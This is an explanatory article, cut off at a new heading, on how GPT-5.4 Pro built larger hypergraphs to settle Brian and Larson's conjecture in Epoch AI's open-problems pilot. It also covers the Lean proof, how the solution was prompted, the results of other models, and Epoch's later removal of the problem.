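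Two arrangements on the same blocks can also be combined. Their added vertices and their limits simply add up, so if both arrangements meet the condition, the combination does too. For larger n, GPT-5.4 Pro used one copy of the 13-vertex arrangement for every 12 units of n. It then added a few more vertices that depend on the remainder:

| Remainder of n after division by 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
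|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra vertices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

### From 43 vertices to 44

At n = 15, the smallest value for which the problem required an improvement, the remainder is 3. One block has a limit of 3, and the other three have a limit of 4. The two extra vertices go into every edge of the three larger blocks:

| Part of the hypergraph | Vertices |
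|---|---|
| Own vertices of the block with limit 3 | 5 |
| Own vertices of the three blocks with limit 4 | 3 · 8 = 24 |
| One for each pair of blocks | 6 |
| One for each set of three blocks | 4 |
| In all four blocks | 3 |
| Extra vertices in the three larger blocks | 2 |
| **Total** | **44** |

The total is therefore 5 + 3·8 + 15 = 44, compared with k₁₅ = 43. Some cases reach the limit of 15 exactly. For example, if one chooses a single edge from one of the larger blocks, up to 4 of the block's vertices count, along with 9 vertices from the basic arrangement and both extra vertices.

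The Python program that GPT-5.4 Pro submitted computes the two-block and four-block totals for each size and uses whichever is larger. It then builds the hypergraph by filling each block with the best smaller hypergraph it has for that limit. The result always has exactly n edges, and the program runs quickly for n up to 100.

To prove a constant factor for all n, GPT-5.4 Pro first computed the totals from n = 15 to n = 59. The smallest ratio of vertices to kₙ in this range is 57/56, or about 1.018. It occurs at n = 32, where the construction has 114 vertices and k₃₂ is 112.

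Larger values of n follow by induction from smaller ones. When n = 4m, the old construction adds 4m vertices to its four blocks, so k_4m = 4k_m + 4m. The new construction adds 4m + ⌊m/3⌋. If n is at least 60, then m is at least 15, so each block already has at least 57/56 times k_m vertices. The number of added vertices is also more than 57/56 times 4m, because ⌊m/3⌋ is larger than m/14. The whole hypergraph therefore has at least 57/56 times k_4m vertices. The argument is almost the same when n is not a multiple of 4.

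This first construction was not the best available for every n. Brian's write-up for Epoch AI lists the earlier bounds, including those from Page's master's thesis, and the recurrence in GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer gives the new totals:

| n | k_n | Page's construction | GPT-5.4 Pro's first construction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 49 | 54 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 62 | 71 |
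| 24 | 76 | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| 30 | 101 | 104 | 104 | 119 |

At n = 20, the first construction has fewer than the 64 vertices needed for Epoch's warm-up. It still solved the full problem, because that required only a constant-factor improvement on k_n.

Page's advantage over k_n shrinks in relative terms as n grows, but the new construction's increases. Powers of 4 show this most clearly, because one can split them into four equal blocks again and again:

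| n | k_n | Four-block construction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 48 | 49 | 1.021 |
| 64 | 256 | 265 | 1.035 |
| 256 | 1,280 | 1,337 | 1.045 |
| 1,024 | 6,144 | 6,457 | 1.051 |

Each round of splitting adds about 13n/12 vertices across all the blocks, and it takes log₄ n = (1/2) log₂ n rounds to get from n down to blocks with a limit of 1. The total therefore grows like (13/24) n log₂ n, whereas k_n grows like (1/2) n log₂ n. As n grows, the four-block construction's advantage over k_n approaches a factor of 13/12, or about 8.3%, though the table shows that it does so slowly.

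### Any number of blocks

Four is not a special number, and in answer to a follow-up question GPT-5.4 Pro gave a version with t blocks, for any t of at least 2. All the blocks have the same limit M. For every set of s blocks, where s is at least 2, the construction adds

M / C(t−1, s−1)

vertices that lie in every edge of those s blocks. As before, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. M has to be a multiple of all the binomial coefficients in the formula, since one cannot add a fraction of a vertex.

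With t = 2, the formula gives M vertices in both blocks, which is Brian and Larson's construction. With t = 4 and M = 3, it gives one vertex for each pair of blocks, one for each triple and three for all four. The earlier example with 14 vertices is the case t = 3 and M = 2.

More blocks require larger numbers. With ten blocks, the smallest possible M is 252, and n is 2,520:

| Blocks in the set (s) | Number of such sets | Vertices added for each set | Vertices added in total |
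|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 120 | 7 | 840 |
| 4 | 210 | 3 | 630 |
| 5 | 252 | 2 | 504 |
| 6 | 210 | 2 | 420 |
| 7 | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| 8 | 45 | 7 | 315 |
| 9 | 10 | 28 | 280 |
| 10 | 1 | 252 | 252 |

There are many medium-sized sets, so each gets few vertices. The totals in the last column are n/2, n/3, n/4 and so on down to n/10.

To show that the arrangement meets the lemma's condition, suppose that a of the t blocks are single and b are idle. An added vertex counts if its set contains exactly one single block, at least one idle block and no crowded block. If the set has j idle blocks, there are a · C(b, j) ways to choose it, and each such set has M / C(t−1, j) vertices. The number of added vertices that count is therefore

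a · M · Σ C(b, j) / C(t−1, j), summed over j from 1 to b.

An identity for binomial coefficients simplifies this sum. If j starts from 0, then

Σ C(b, j) / C(t−1, j) = t / (t−b).

For t = 4 and b = 2, for instance, the terms are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 2, the value of t / (t−b). The general proof rewrites each term as C(t−1−j, b−j) / C(t−1, b). The numerators lie along a diagonal of Pascal's triangle and add up to C(t, b). Dividing C(t, b) by C(t−1, b) gives t / (t−b).

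The term for j = 0 is 1, and removing it leaves b / (t−b). The number of added vertices that count is thus

bM · a / (t−b).

There are at most t single and idle blocks in total, so a is at most t−b and the fraction a / (t−b) is at most 1. The number of added vertices that count is therefore at most bM, the combined limit of the idle blocks. If no block is crowded, a equals t−b and the arrangement reaches this limit exactly, as the four-block version did.

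There are C(t, s) sets of s blocks, and multiplying this by M / C(t−1, s−1) gives tM/s. Writing h_t for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, the construction adds tM(h_t − 1) vertices in all. This gives the recurrence

H(tM) ≥ t · H(M) + tM(h_t − 1).

With t = 4 and M = 3, the last term is 12 · (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), which is 13 again.

Each round of splitting now adds about n(h_t − 1) vertices, and there are about ln n / ln t rounds. For a fixed t, H(n) is therefore at least

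((h_t − 1) / ln t) · n ln n,

minus at most some multiple of n. That correction covers the values of n that do not divide evenly into blocks. The coefficient increases with t:

| Blocks (t) | h_t − 1 | Coefficient of n ln n | Long-run ratio to k_n | Smallest n that divides exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.083 | 0.781 | 1.083 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.929 | 0.838 | 1.161 | 2,520 |
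| 100 | 4.187 | 0.909 | 1.261 | About 7 × 10⁴⁰ |

As t grows, h_t approaches ln t + 0.577, so the coefficient is about 1 − 0.423/ln t. This tends to 1 very slowly, taking about 4,700 blocks to reach 0.95. The limit is more useful for theory than for building a large hypergraph for a particular n, since even the 100-block version first applies exactly at a 41-digit n.

It still settles the main theoretical question. For any number below 1, some choice of t makes the coefficient larger than that number, and the bound then holds for all sufficiently large n. Brian and Larson had already proved that H(n) is less than n ln n + 0.578n + 0.5. So H(n) divided by n ln n tends to 1, as they had conjectured. For large n, H(n) is about 2 ln 2, or 1.386, times as large as k_n.

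The result does not settle the question about ideals that the hypergraph problem came from. Brian and Larson define I(n) as the smallest number of incompatible pairs of ideals that guarantees a set choosing between at least n of them. They proved that I(n + 1) is at most H(n) + 1, so upper bounds on H carry over to I, but lower bounds do not. To get a lower bound on I(n), they had to label the vertices within each edge to represent the choice between two ideals. GPT-5.4 Pro's hypergraphs have no such labels, so by themselves they leave the lower bound on I(n) at about (1/2) n log₂ n.

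### Why the two bounds meet

Brian and Larson's proof of the upper bound weights its inequalities by the reciprocals of the entries in row n−1 of Pascal's triangle. GPT-5.4 Pro's construction uses the reciprocals of the entries in row t−1 to decide how many vertices each set of blocks should get. The two arguments also rely on the same identity. Replacing n with t and k with t−b in the upper-bound proof's version, then reversing the order of the terms, gives the version that makes the construction work.

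The upper bound, n + n/2 + n/3 + … + n/n, has the same form as the construction. A hypergraph would reach this bound if it had n vertices in exactly one edge, n/2 in exactly two edges, n/3 in exactly three, and so on, spread evenly over the edges. The construction arranges its added vertices in this way, but with blocks in place of edges. With four blocks and n = 12, there are 6 vertices in exactly two blocks, 4 in exactly three and 3 in all four, and the limits for the blocks' own vertices add up to 12.

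If fractions of a vertex were allowed, n blocks, each with one vertex, one edge and a limit of 1, would reach the upper bound directly. No block could be crowded, because each would have only one edge, and the formula would give exactly n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) vertices. Most sets of blocks, however, would receive only a small fraction of a vertex. Larger blocks make the numbers whole, but they contain several edges, and choosing more than one edge from the same block leaves part of the limit unused. Splitting the blocks again recovers some of this loss, and with enough blocks the rest becomes negligible compared with n ln n.

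Brian made a similar observation when he confirmed the solution for Epoch AI. He said it removes an inefficiency in the old lower bound and "in some sense mirrors the intricacy of our upper-bound construction". The n = 12 example shows this inefficiency. He also said that matching bounds are quite good for a Ramsey-theoretic problem, and that he wanted to better understand why they match so well.

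### The proof in Lean

Math Inc., a company that develops AI for formal mathematics, translated the argument into Lean. Reservoir, the Lean package index, lists a release dated 13 March 2026 (*FrontierMathOpenHypergraphs*, 2026). The project's documentation, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, gives the proof's length as about 6,300 lines. The unit distance proof is 1.2 million lines long. This one is shorter probably because the argument needs little more than finite sets and binomial coefficients.

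The Lean version includes the substitution lemma and the lower bound for every fixed t. It calls the general arrangements Lubell frames, after the mathematician David Lubell, whose best-known inequality also weights sets by the reciprocals of binomial coefficients. From these bounds, it proves that for any number c below 2 ln 2, H(n)/k_n is at least c once n is large enough. It does not include the upper bound, which Brian and Larson proved in their published paper, so a computer has checked only the new half of the result that H(n) grows like n ln n.

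The Lean version also improves the constant. It proves that H(n) is at least (26/25) k_n for every n from 15 onwards, which is 4% above k_n, compared with 1.8% in the first answer. At n = 15, k_n is 43 and the bound is 44.72, so some hypergraph has at least 45 vertices, compared with 44 in the first construction.

The stronger figures probably come from a search that GPT-5.4 Pro ran later in the conversation, for n from 15 to 25. According to Epoch AI's transcript, the model looked for better ways to combine blocks and reported the largest hypergraphs it found, but did not claim they were the largest possible. It checked every choice of edges for n = 15, 17 and 21 (2,097,151 choices at n = 21). For the other values, it relied on a condition like the one in the substitution lemma.

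The Lean version proves that H(20) is at least 65. That is three more vertices than the first construction has and one more than Page's, but one short of the 66 in Epoch's single challenge.

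## How the answer was obtained, and which other models found it

GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem in its first reply to Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, whose prompt contained no hint about the method. It proved Brian and Larson's conjecture only later in the conversation, after Barreto and Price sent it the paper and asked how far it could improve the bound. Several other models have since solved the problem as Epoch posed it, but nobody has checked whether they could prove the general result.

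### From a failed test to the announcement

Epoch AI had pre-release access to GPT-5.4 Pro and tried it on the open problems, but the model solved none of them. It made some new observations on one problem, though Epoch reported that the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and considered them relatively uninteresting. Epoch's report was public by 6 March 2026, when the website longform.social covered it.

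Barreto and Price had their solution by 13 March, when Math Inc. released its Lean translation of the proof. Geby Jaff elicited another solution soon after, according to Epoch AI. Will Brian, who had contributed the problem, confirmed Barreto and Price's solution, and Epoch announced it on 23 March. Brian said he had wondered whether the model's approach might be possible, but it had "seemed hard to work out".

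This was the first AI solution that Epoch counted, but apparently not the first that AI produced for a problem in the pilot. According to Epoch's changelog, the problem that it removed on 5 March as too minor to publish also had an AI-generated solution, which people then developed further.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes Price as a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics and Barreto as a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. In late 2025, they helped start a craze for solving Erdős problems with AI by giving randomly chosen ones to the free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

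### The first prompt

According to the transcript published by Epoch AI, Barreto and Price began by telling GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet. They described the task as a test of how well it could find "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions" and asked for a full solution. After stating the problem, they reminded it that the argument might need creative and novel elements.

The mathematical content was the same as in Epoch's official prompt. It consisted of the definition of H(n), the recurrence for k_n, and the requirement that the improvement begin by n = 15. Barreto and Price did not suggest splitting a hypergraph into four blocks or adding vertices that lie in only some of the blocks.

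The framing was different, though, and may have helped. Both prompts asked the model to show that a better bound holds, but the official one, on Epoch AI's page for the problem, does not present the task as a test of creativity. In Epoch AI's launch tests, earlier models sometimes gave up on a problem because they recognised it as open. A model that thinks it is taking a test and cannot look the problem up has less reason to give up.

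At the launch, Epoch had already mentioned a "whimsical" prompt that told a model to believe in itself. The prompt was used in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms. Testing whether such wording makes a difference would take many attempts with each version of the prompt, rather than one successful conversation.

The first answer was enough to solve Epoch's problem. It included the four-block construction, a proof of the constant-factor improvement and the Python program. Barreto and Price had not yet given the model any feedback.

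### After the first answer

Barreto and Price next asked how the new bound grows for large n. GPT-5.4 Pro calculated that the bound's advantage over k_n approaches about 8.3%. It analysed only the construction it already had, as they had asked, and did not suggest that more blocks might give a better bound.

They gave the most help in their third message. They sent the model a link to Brian and Larson's paper, pointed out that the two had conjectured a better constant, and asked how far the model could improve it. The conjecture suggested that a larger improvement was possible. The paper also provided an exact target, because its upper bound limits what any construction can achieve.

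GPT-5.4 Pro answered with the construction for any number of blocks. Together with the upper bound in the paper, this proves the conjecture.

The paper may also have helped with the method, since its proof of the upper bound and the general construction both rely on reciprocals of binomial coefficients. But the model had found one case of this pattern, the four-block arrangement, before anyone gave it the paper, although it may have known the paper from its training.

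People supplied only the question for the constant-factor improvement, but for the conjecture they also chose the next goal and gave the model the relevant paper. The model still had to find the construction and prove that it worked. Epoch's announcement describes the solved problem as a conjecture from the 2019 paper, which fits the third answer better than the first.

Barreto and Price also asked for better hypergraphs at small values of n, so GPT-5.4 Pro searched from n = 15 to n = 25. Finally, they asked for a self-contained report with enough detail to satisfy journal reviewers and a section on how to generate the hypergraphs in practice. The model produced a PDF, its source file and accompanying code. The documentation of *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* lists the model as the report's author and Barreto and Price as its prompters.

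### Six models, four attempts each

After the first solution, Epoch finished the scaffold it had been building for the open problems and ran six other models in it. One was the ordinary version of GPT-5.4, which uses less computing power than the Pro version. Each model had four attempts at the hypergraph problem:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
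|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 | 1–81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |

The success counts come from Epoch AI. The intervals, calculated from those counts, give the long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result if the attempts are independent. For example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would fail four times in a row with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

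Epoch ran the last three models in the table to find out which model could first solve the problem. It could not test Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. Four attempts per model are too few to tell. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, but if the two were equally good, a single success among their eight attempts would be equally likely to come from either. Even the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 is weak evidence. If they were equally good and had two successes between them, both would come from GPT-5.4 about 21% of the time.

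The evidence is stronger when the models are compared as two groups. The three models that solved the problem succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts, and the other three in none of 12. If all 24 attempts had the same chance of success, there would be about a 1.9% chance of all five successes falling in the first group. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the groups are defined by which models succeeded. Still, the split matches the models' generations, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are newer versions of two models that failed. AI therefore probably became better at this problem within a few months, though the results do not show which model could solve it first.

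The results also make Epoch's first failure with GPT-5.4 Pro less surprising. Even a model that can solve the problem half the time could fail by chance, and the prompt or the tools available to the model could also explain the failure. The successes of the ordinary GPT-5.4 suggest that the Pro version's extra computing power was not essential.

A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 used about 250,000 tokens in a successful attempt. That is about a quarter of the limit Epoch later described for its standard runs.

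The other models found constructions good enough to pass the verifier, but they may have achieved less than GPT-5.4 Pro. A program can pass without a proof that it beats k_n by a constant factor for every n from 15 onwards, and Epoch did not check whether the other models could write a self-contained proof of this. GPT-5.4 Pro gave such a proof in its first answer and later proved the conjecture as well.

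### The Clever Hans objection

In a comment on Epoch AI's announcement, one reader described the way the solution was obtained as "Clever Hans territory". The reader argued that people had done the real work, because Barreto, Price and the mathematician who posed the problem had together found a sequence of prompts that made the model produce the solution.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to the questioner's small, unconscious movements. It generally failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

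The comparison does not work well here because no one knew the answer to the hypergraph problem. Epoch credits Barreto and Price with eliciting the solution and Brian with confirming it, and does not mention Brian taking part in the conversation. The model also solved the problem in its first reply, before anyone had shown approval of its work by writing "Great!"

Barreto and Price did help the model by asking it to show that a better constant exists, which implied that an improvement was possible. But Epoch's official prompt implied the same. People working on the problem also had this information, and they had still not found a better construction. Brian had explained in the problem's write-up for Epoch AI why he and others expected one to exist.

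The objection is more reasonable for the conjecture, because Barreto and Price chose that goal for the model and gave it a paper containing the matching upper bound. But they did not describe the construction or suggest how to prove it. Their help was like that of a supervisor who gives a student a paper and asks whether the student's result can be improved.

People can also influence the outcome by choosing which conversation to publish. Readers cannot tell from a single transcript how many other attempts failed, either by Barreto and Price or by anyone else with access to the model. But three other models succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts in Epoch's later runs, which suggests that success did not depend on an extremely rare conversation.

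These runs would be weaker evidence if the models had found the solution online. Math Inc.'s Lean translation came out on 13 March, and Epoch said in July that its standard runs allow models to search the web. The three models that failed used the same scaffold and so presumably had the same chance to find a published solution, which makes copying less likely but does not rule it out.

Epoch published the conversation, so anyone can check what Barreto and Price contributed to it. When another reader on Hacker News complained that the details of human involvement in AI mathematics are "always hazy", which is often a fair complaint, others pointed out that this conversation was public.

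### Barreto and OpenAI

Barreto later announced he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The article was about Erdős problem 1196, which Price had solved with a single prompt to the same model. On 21 May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) still described Barreto as a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge.

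Brian confirmed the solution to the hypergraph problem, and a computer has checked the proof of the new lower bound, so the result does not depend on Barreto's own account. If it did, it would be a serious concern that he is about to work for OpenAI and has an interest in making its models look good. Models from Anthropic and Google also solved the problem in Epoch's scaffold, so the result is evidence about their models too.

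### The planned paper

Brian plans to write up the solution for publication and may include further work based on the model's ideas. Barreto and Price can choose to be coauthors, but Epoch's announcement doesn't mention this option for Jaff. In November 2026, about eight months after the announcement, Epoch's page for the problem still described the paper as planned and did not link to a published version.

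Writing the paper may take a lot of human work even though the proof already exists. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw proof for Erdős problem 1196 was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. The hypergraph proof had one advantage, since Math Inc. had already translated the lower bound into Lean by the time Epoch announced the solution.

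For now, the main accounts of the solution are GPT-5.4 Pro's own report, titled *A constant-factor lower bound for H(n)*, and the Lean project, which includes a paper. Epoch wrote in March that Brian planned to publish the solution, consistent with his earlier prediction that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialty journal. No journal is known to have accepted it.

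## What the first solution showed, and why the problem was removed

The hypergraph solution was the first that Epoch announced, but GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved another of the pilot's 14 problems. David Turturean, who also worked on the book graphs, obtained that solution by running the model in his own scaffold. Epoch then reconsidered the problem, decided that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right, and removed it. The removal is dated 5 March 2026 in the changelog and 12 March in the notice in Epoch AI's *Explicit Deformations of Algebras*. Both dates are before the announcement on 23 March, so "first" means the first AI solution to a problem that Epoch still considered worth including.

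### The algebra problem

Gergely Bérczi contributed the withdrawn problem, which concerns deformations of algebras. An algebra here is a system of expressions that one can add and multiply, with rules that make some products zero. A deformation is a family of algebras that depends on a number ε and turns into a different algebra when ε reaches zero.

Epoch AI's *Deformations of Curvilinear Algebras to Monomial Algebras*, the original write-up, includes a small example. The starting algebra contains the expressions a + bt + ct², and t³ counts as zero. The target algebra contains the expressions a + bx + cy, and the product of any two variables counts as zero. These rules connect them:

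```
x² = 0        xy = 0        y² = εx
```

If ε is not zero, x equals y²/ε, so one can write every expression using y alone. The rule xy = 0 becomes y³ = 0, which gives the starting algebra with y in place of t. If ε is zero, the last rule becomes y² = 0, which gives the target algebra.

The pilot problem asked for rules of this kind for algebras with 22 coefficients instead of three. The starting algebra contains the powers of t up to t²¹. The target contains the number 1 and the first seven powers of each of three variables, and the product of any two different variables is zero. Bérczi calls this shape a spider with three legs.

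Bérczi and a colleague had already proved that such a deformation exists for every target of this general type, but their proof does not give the rules. Explicit rules would help with calculations in geometry, and Bérczi expected that finding them for one spider would point to a general method. Epoch AI later concluded that a general method would be publishable, but that there was no reason to expect that solving a single case would lead to one. It admitted it should have noticed this before accepting the problem, and changed how it selects problems.

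Epoch still called the result a "highly non-trivial worked family of examples" and said Turturean and Bérczi were preparing a preprint. The solution is further evidence that elicitation matters, because GPT-5.2 Pro had made little progress on the open problems when Epoch tried it in the web app.

### How much the hypergraph solution mattered

Epoch had better grounds for announcing the hypergraph solution. Brian had posed and rated the problem before anyone knew the answer, so nobody could have picked the question to suit the result. He and Larson had failed to solve it in 2019 and, according to Epoch AI, in several attempts since. In comments published by Epoch AI, Brian called the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". The solution's leading term matches the upper bound, so no later construction can improve that term.

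In an episode of Epoch AI's podcast recorded before the launch, Daniel Litt proposed judging any AI proof by whether you would be excited if a human had written it. Judging by Brian's reaction, the solution clearly passes that test, although he is hardly neutral because he posed the problem himself.

The main reason for caution is that few people had tried to solve the hypergraph problem. Litt said most open problems have received little attention. Mathematicians specialise so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand the words in a given problem, and some of these problems may be easy. The hypergraph problem's wording is simple, but Brian estimated that only about ten mathematicians knew it well.

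Lack of attention is not the whole explanation, however, because the people who knew the problem best had returned to it repeatedly. Litt's standard for a "mildly interesting" conjecture was that someone had stated it in print, at least one person really cared about it, and ideally someone had spent a few hours on it. The hypergraph problem was well above that standard, but it had received far less attention than a problem that a whole field has worked on.

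Brian had also wondered whether the model's approach might be possible, so the idea was less original than if it had surprised him completely. But he had found the approach hard to work out, and GPT-5.4 Pro did work it out, which was necessary to improve the bound.

The later successes of other models are harder to interpret. As Litt pointed out, an AI solution is partly a sign that the AI is capable and partly a sign that the problem was easy. Repeated solutions make luck a less likely explanation, but they also make it more likely that the problem was easier than Brian's estimate of one to three months for an expert. Litt had guessed that the models of the time could solve some mildly interesting conjectures given roughly a million tries. The three newer models that solved this problem in Epoch's scaffold needed no more than four tries each. Better models probably account for part of that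 difference, since the older ones Epoch tested all failed.

The solution is best understood as new mathematics of modest importance that a specialist might have found in a few months of concentrated work. It was still more than most people could have expected from an AI system's first reply to a prompt.

### The five caveats applied

Epoch had listed in advance five reasons why a solution might be less impressive than it looked. The reason about collaboration barely applies to the problem as Epoch posed it, because the opening prompt in Epoch's transcript gave no hint about the method. The model also did the generalising itself, although people gave it the conjecture as a target.

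Prior art is harder to rule out. Epoch thought well-known problems were unlikely to have forgotten earlier results, but this problem was obscure, and researchers in another area could have studied the same pattern under a different name. Brian, who had followed the problem since 2019, mentioned no such result when he confirmed the solution. Weighting sets by the reciprocals of binomial coefficients is an old technique, but no one had used it to improve the lower bound, and Epoch's caveat does not cover new uses of old techniques.

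The solution and the proof of the conjecture used almost no conventional computing power. Neither depends on a large search, and a patient person could check the four-block arrangement by hand.

Barreto and Price obtained both a program that passed the tests and a proof that holds for every n, and Brian got the faster-growing bound he wanted. If they had obtained only the program, a misspecified verifier would have been a real concern.

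Sample bias remains a reasonable concern. The problem asks for a construction in combinatorics, and before the launch Litt thought that models made a more serious attempt at combinatorics than at algebraic geometry, where he said they mostly looked for something close in the literature and went a step or two beyond it. Bérczi's problem came from algebraic geometry, but it also asked for an explicit object that a program could check.

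Epoch eventually dropped the hypergraph problem because it had overrated the problem, a possibility that none of the five caveats covers. The caveats concern how AI might reach a solution, or how well success would carry over to other mathematics.

### The removal on 31 July

Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem when it enlarged the collection. Epoch wrote in a note on the problem's page that the problem was not notable enough to belong, and that the content of the AI solution did not affect this judgement. It did not explain which requirement the problem failed.

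The definition of the lowest tier, published by Epoch AI with the enlarged collection, suggests an answer. The following comparison is an inference from that definition and the problem's known history:

| Requirement for the Moderately Interesting tier | Hypergraph problem |
|---|---|
| Someone posed it at least 10 years ago | No. It was just under seven years old. |
| At least two independent teams have worked on it | Doubtful. Brian and Larson were one team, and the students who worked on it were at Brian's university. |
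| It has connections to broader questions | Yes, to infinite series and ideals. |

The problem would not have been old enough to qualify until 2029. The higher tiers have no minimum age, so a recent problem can enter the collection if it is important enough, but Brian had never rated his problem that highly.

The pilot had no ten-year rule, and by Brian's ratings the hypergraph problem met the pilot's conditions. It seems to have failed only a standard that Epoch published on the day of the removal, whereas Bérczi's problem failed a condition that Epoch had set before accepting it. Epoch's staff may have had a higher standard in mind from the beginning, but contributors and readers could not have known that.

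The labels are also confusing. Epoch still lists the hypergraph problem as "Moderately interesting", though it supposedly does not meet the minimum for that tier. Bérczi's problem is labeled "Novel example", which is not one of the four tiers.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Epoch AI had tried to prevent people from deciding, after AI passed a test, that the test was too easy to count. At the launch, it called the collection "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems.

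There is a serious case that Epoch then did what it had hoped to avoid. The point of recording a judgement in advance is to keep it when the result arrives, but Epoch revised its judgement four months after announcing the solution. According to Epoch's changelog, AI had solved both of the problems it removed because they did not matter enough, while the three it removed because of their verifiers were all unsolved. Epoch wrote in July that it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after its solution, and removing a problem is a stronger step.

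Epoch could have produced this pattern of removals without any wish to belittle AI. Less important problems attract fewer mathematicians, so more of the easy ones stay open, and AI is likely to solve those first. A solution also gives people a reason to re-examine a problem, and Epoch noticed the flaw in Bérczi's problem only after it was solved. If that is why problems were removed, an equally unimportant problem might stay in the collection as long as nobody solved it. The book graph problem is some evidence that Epoch applied the new standard fairly. It was in the same tier of the pilot and is still in the collection, but it goes back to work from 1978 and several groups have worked on it.

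Epoch's statement that the content of the solution made no difference rules out the proof's simplicity as the reason for removing the problem. It leaves open whether Epoch would have removed the problem if it had still been unsolved. If the problem's age and the number of teams were the reasons, Epoch could have removed it for the same reasons in January, before there was a solution.

In Epoch's defence, the page still marks the problem as solved by AI and includes Brian's praise, so Epoch did not hide or reinterpret the solution. A low bar would also have drawn the opposite complaint, that AI companies could collect easy successes on questions few people cared about. Solutions to the remaining problems should now be more convincing, because Epoch raised the standard before anyone had solved them.

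Mathematicians often judge work in hindsight, including their own. Litt said on Epoch AI's podcast that he and Aaron Landesman had solved a 40-year-old problem but had not published the result in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, because the solution turned out not to be very interesting. Epoch, by contrast, says it was judging only the question, not the solution.

On balance, Epoch did change its criteria for the collection after the problem was solved, but this did not change the evidence about what GPT-5.4 Pro can do. Litt treats a problem's interest and difficulty as separate, and the removal concerns only interest. Brian's estimate of how long an expert would need is no more or less reliable than before. The removal mainly affects people who count successes, because anyone who uses the current list to measure what AI achieved in early 2026 will miss both this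 solution and the one to Bérczi's problem. It would have been better to keep a separate total for the pilot, based on the pilot's own ratings.

### Research taste

Epoch AI also hoped the collection would help track "research taste", which it described as skill in choosing the right direction and noticing the right patterns. It suggested that if AI systems could solve problems that had resisted significant human effort, they might be moving towards superhuman taste in research generally. But it acknowledged that mathematics might be unusually easy for AI, as chess and Go were, or that AI might solve the problems inelegantly.

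The hypergraph solution is some evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro has taste in choosing a method. Earlier models often kept refining a rough candidate when a problem probably needed a new idea. GPT-5.4 Pro instead looked for a rule for combining blocks, and found one that reduces arbitrarily large hypergraphs to a few dozen cases. The solution also has some elegance, and Brian admired how it mirrors the upper bound.

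The solution is much weaker evidence of taste in choosing questions, because Brian had posed the problem. GPT-5.4 Pro did not suggest using more than four blocks until people showed it the conjecture, although a mathematician would probably have wondered about this unprompted. Any collection of fixed problems has the same limitation, because someone else has decided what is worth asking.

Litt had a more demanding idea of taste. Before the launch, he listed several things he had not yet seen from AI, including an interesting new definition, a good conjecture, a new theory, and a technique with no clear precursor in the literature. The model's proof depends on an arrangement of blocks called a "frame". This definition is useful for this problem but has not yet proved useful for others.

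He was fairly sceptical of AI in general at the time. He compared the open problems AI had solved to easy or middling questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said that the ideas models gave him for deep open problems were almost always nonsense. But he thought it quite likely that AI would resolve many mildly interesting conjectures within a year. The hypergraph solution came about two months later, and people had worked harder on that problem than his prediction required.

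By July, Litt was writing in the commentary published by Epoch AI that AI systems were "starting to do genuinely interesting new mathematics". He did not mention the hypergraph problem, and more important results, including the one on unit distances, had appeared by then, so the hypergraph solution probably had little to do with his change of view. He expected AI to solve a batch of the easier problems in the collection over the following months and years, and then to slow down.

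Litt also wrote that the benchmark's lessons about AI would be much easier to understand in retrospect. This is compatible with his earlier warning that judging difficulty after the fact leads people to move the goalposts, if hindsight is used to ask whether a method is new and not to decide that a problem must have been easy. In July, Epoch AI similarly wrote that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques, and that only studying the solutions could show which problems needed new theory.

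One test Litt suggested on the podcast was to wait five years and count the new results that use a solution's ideas. The hypergraph solution is less than a year old, so it is too early to apply that test.

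## Later solutions and the problem of credit

By mid-September 2026, AI had helped solve at least three problems that matter more to mathematicians than the hypergraph problem. The solutions were a description of the symmetries of the 2-adic numbers, a polynomial for the Mathieu group M23, and a Hadamard matrix of order 668. AI's share of the mathematics is harder to determine for these problems than for the hypergraph problem. GPT-5.4 Pro's conversation about hypergraphs is public, but no comparable record shows who had which idea in the later solutions.

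### The 2-adic numbers

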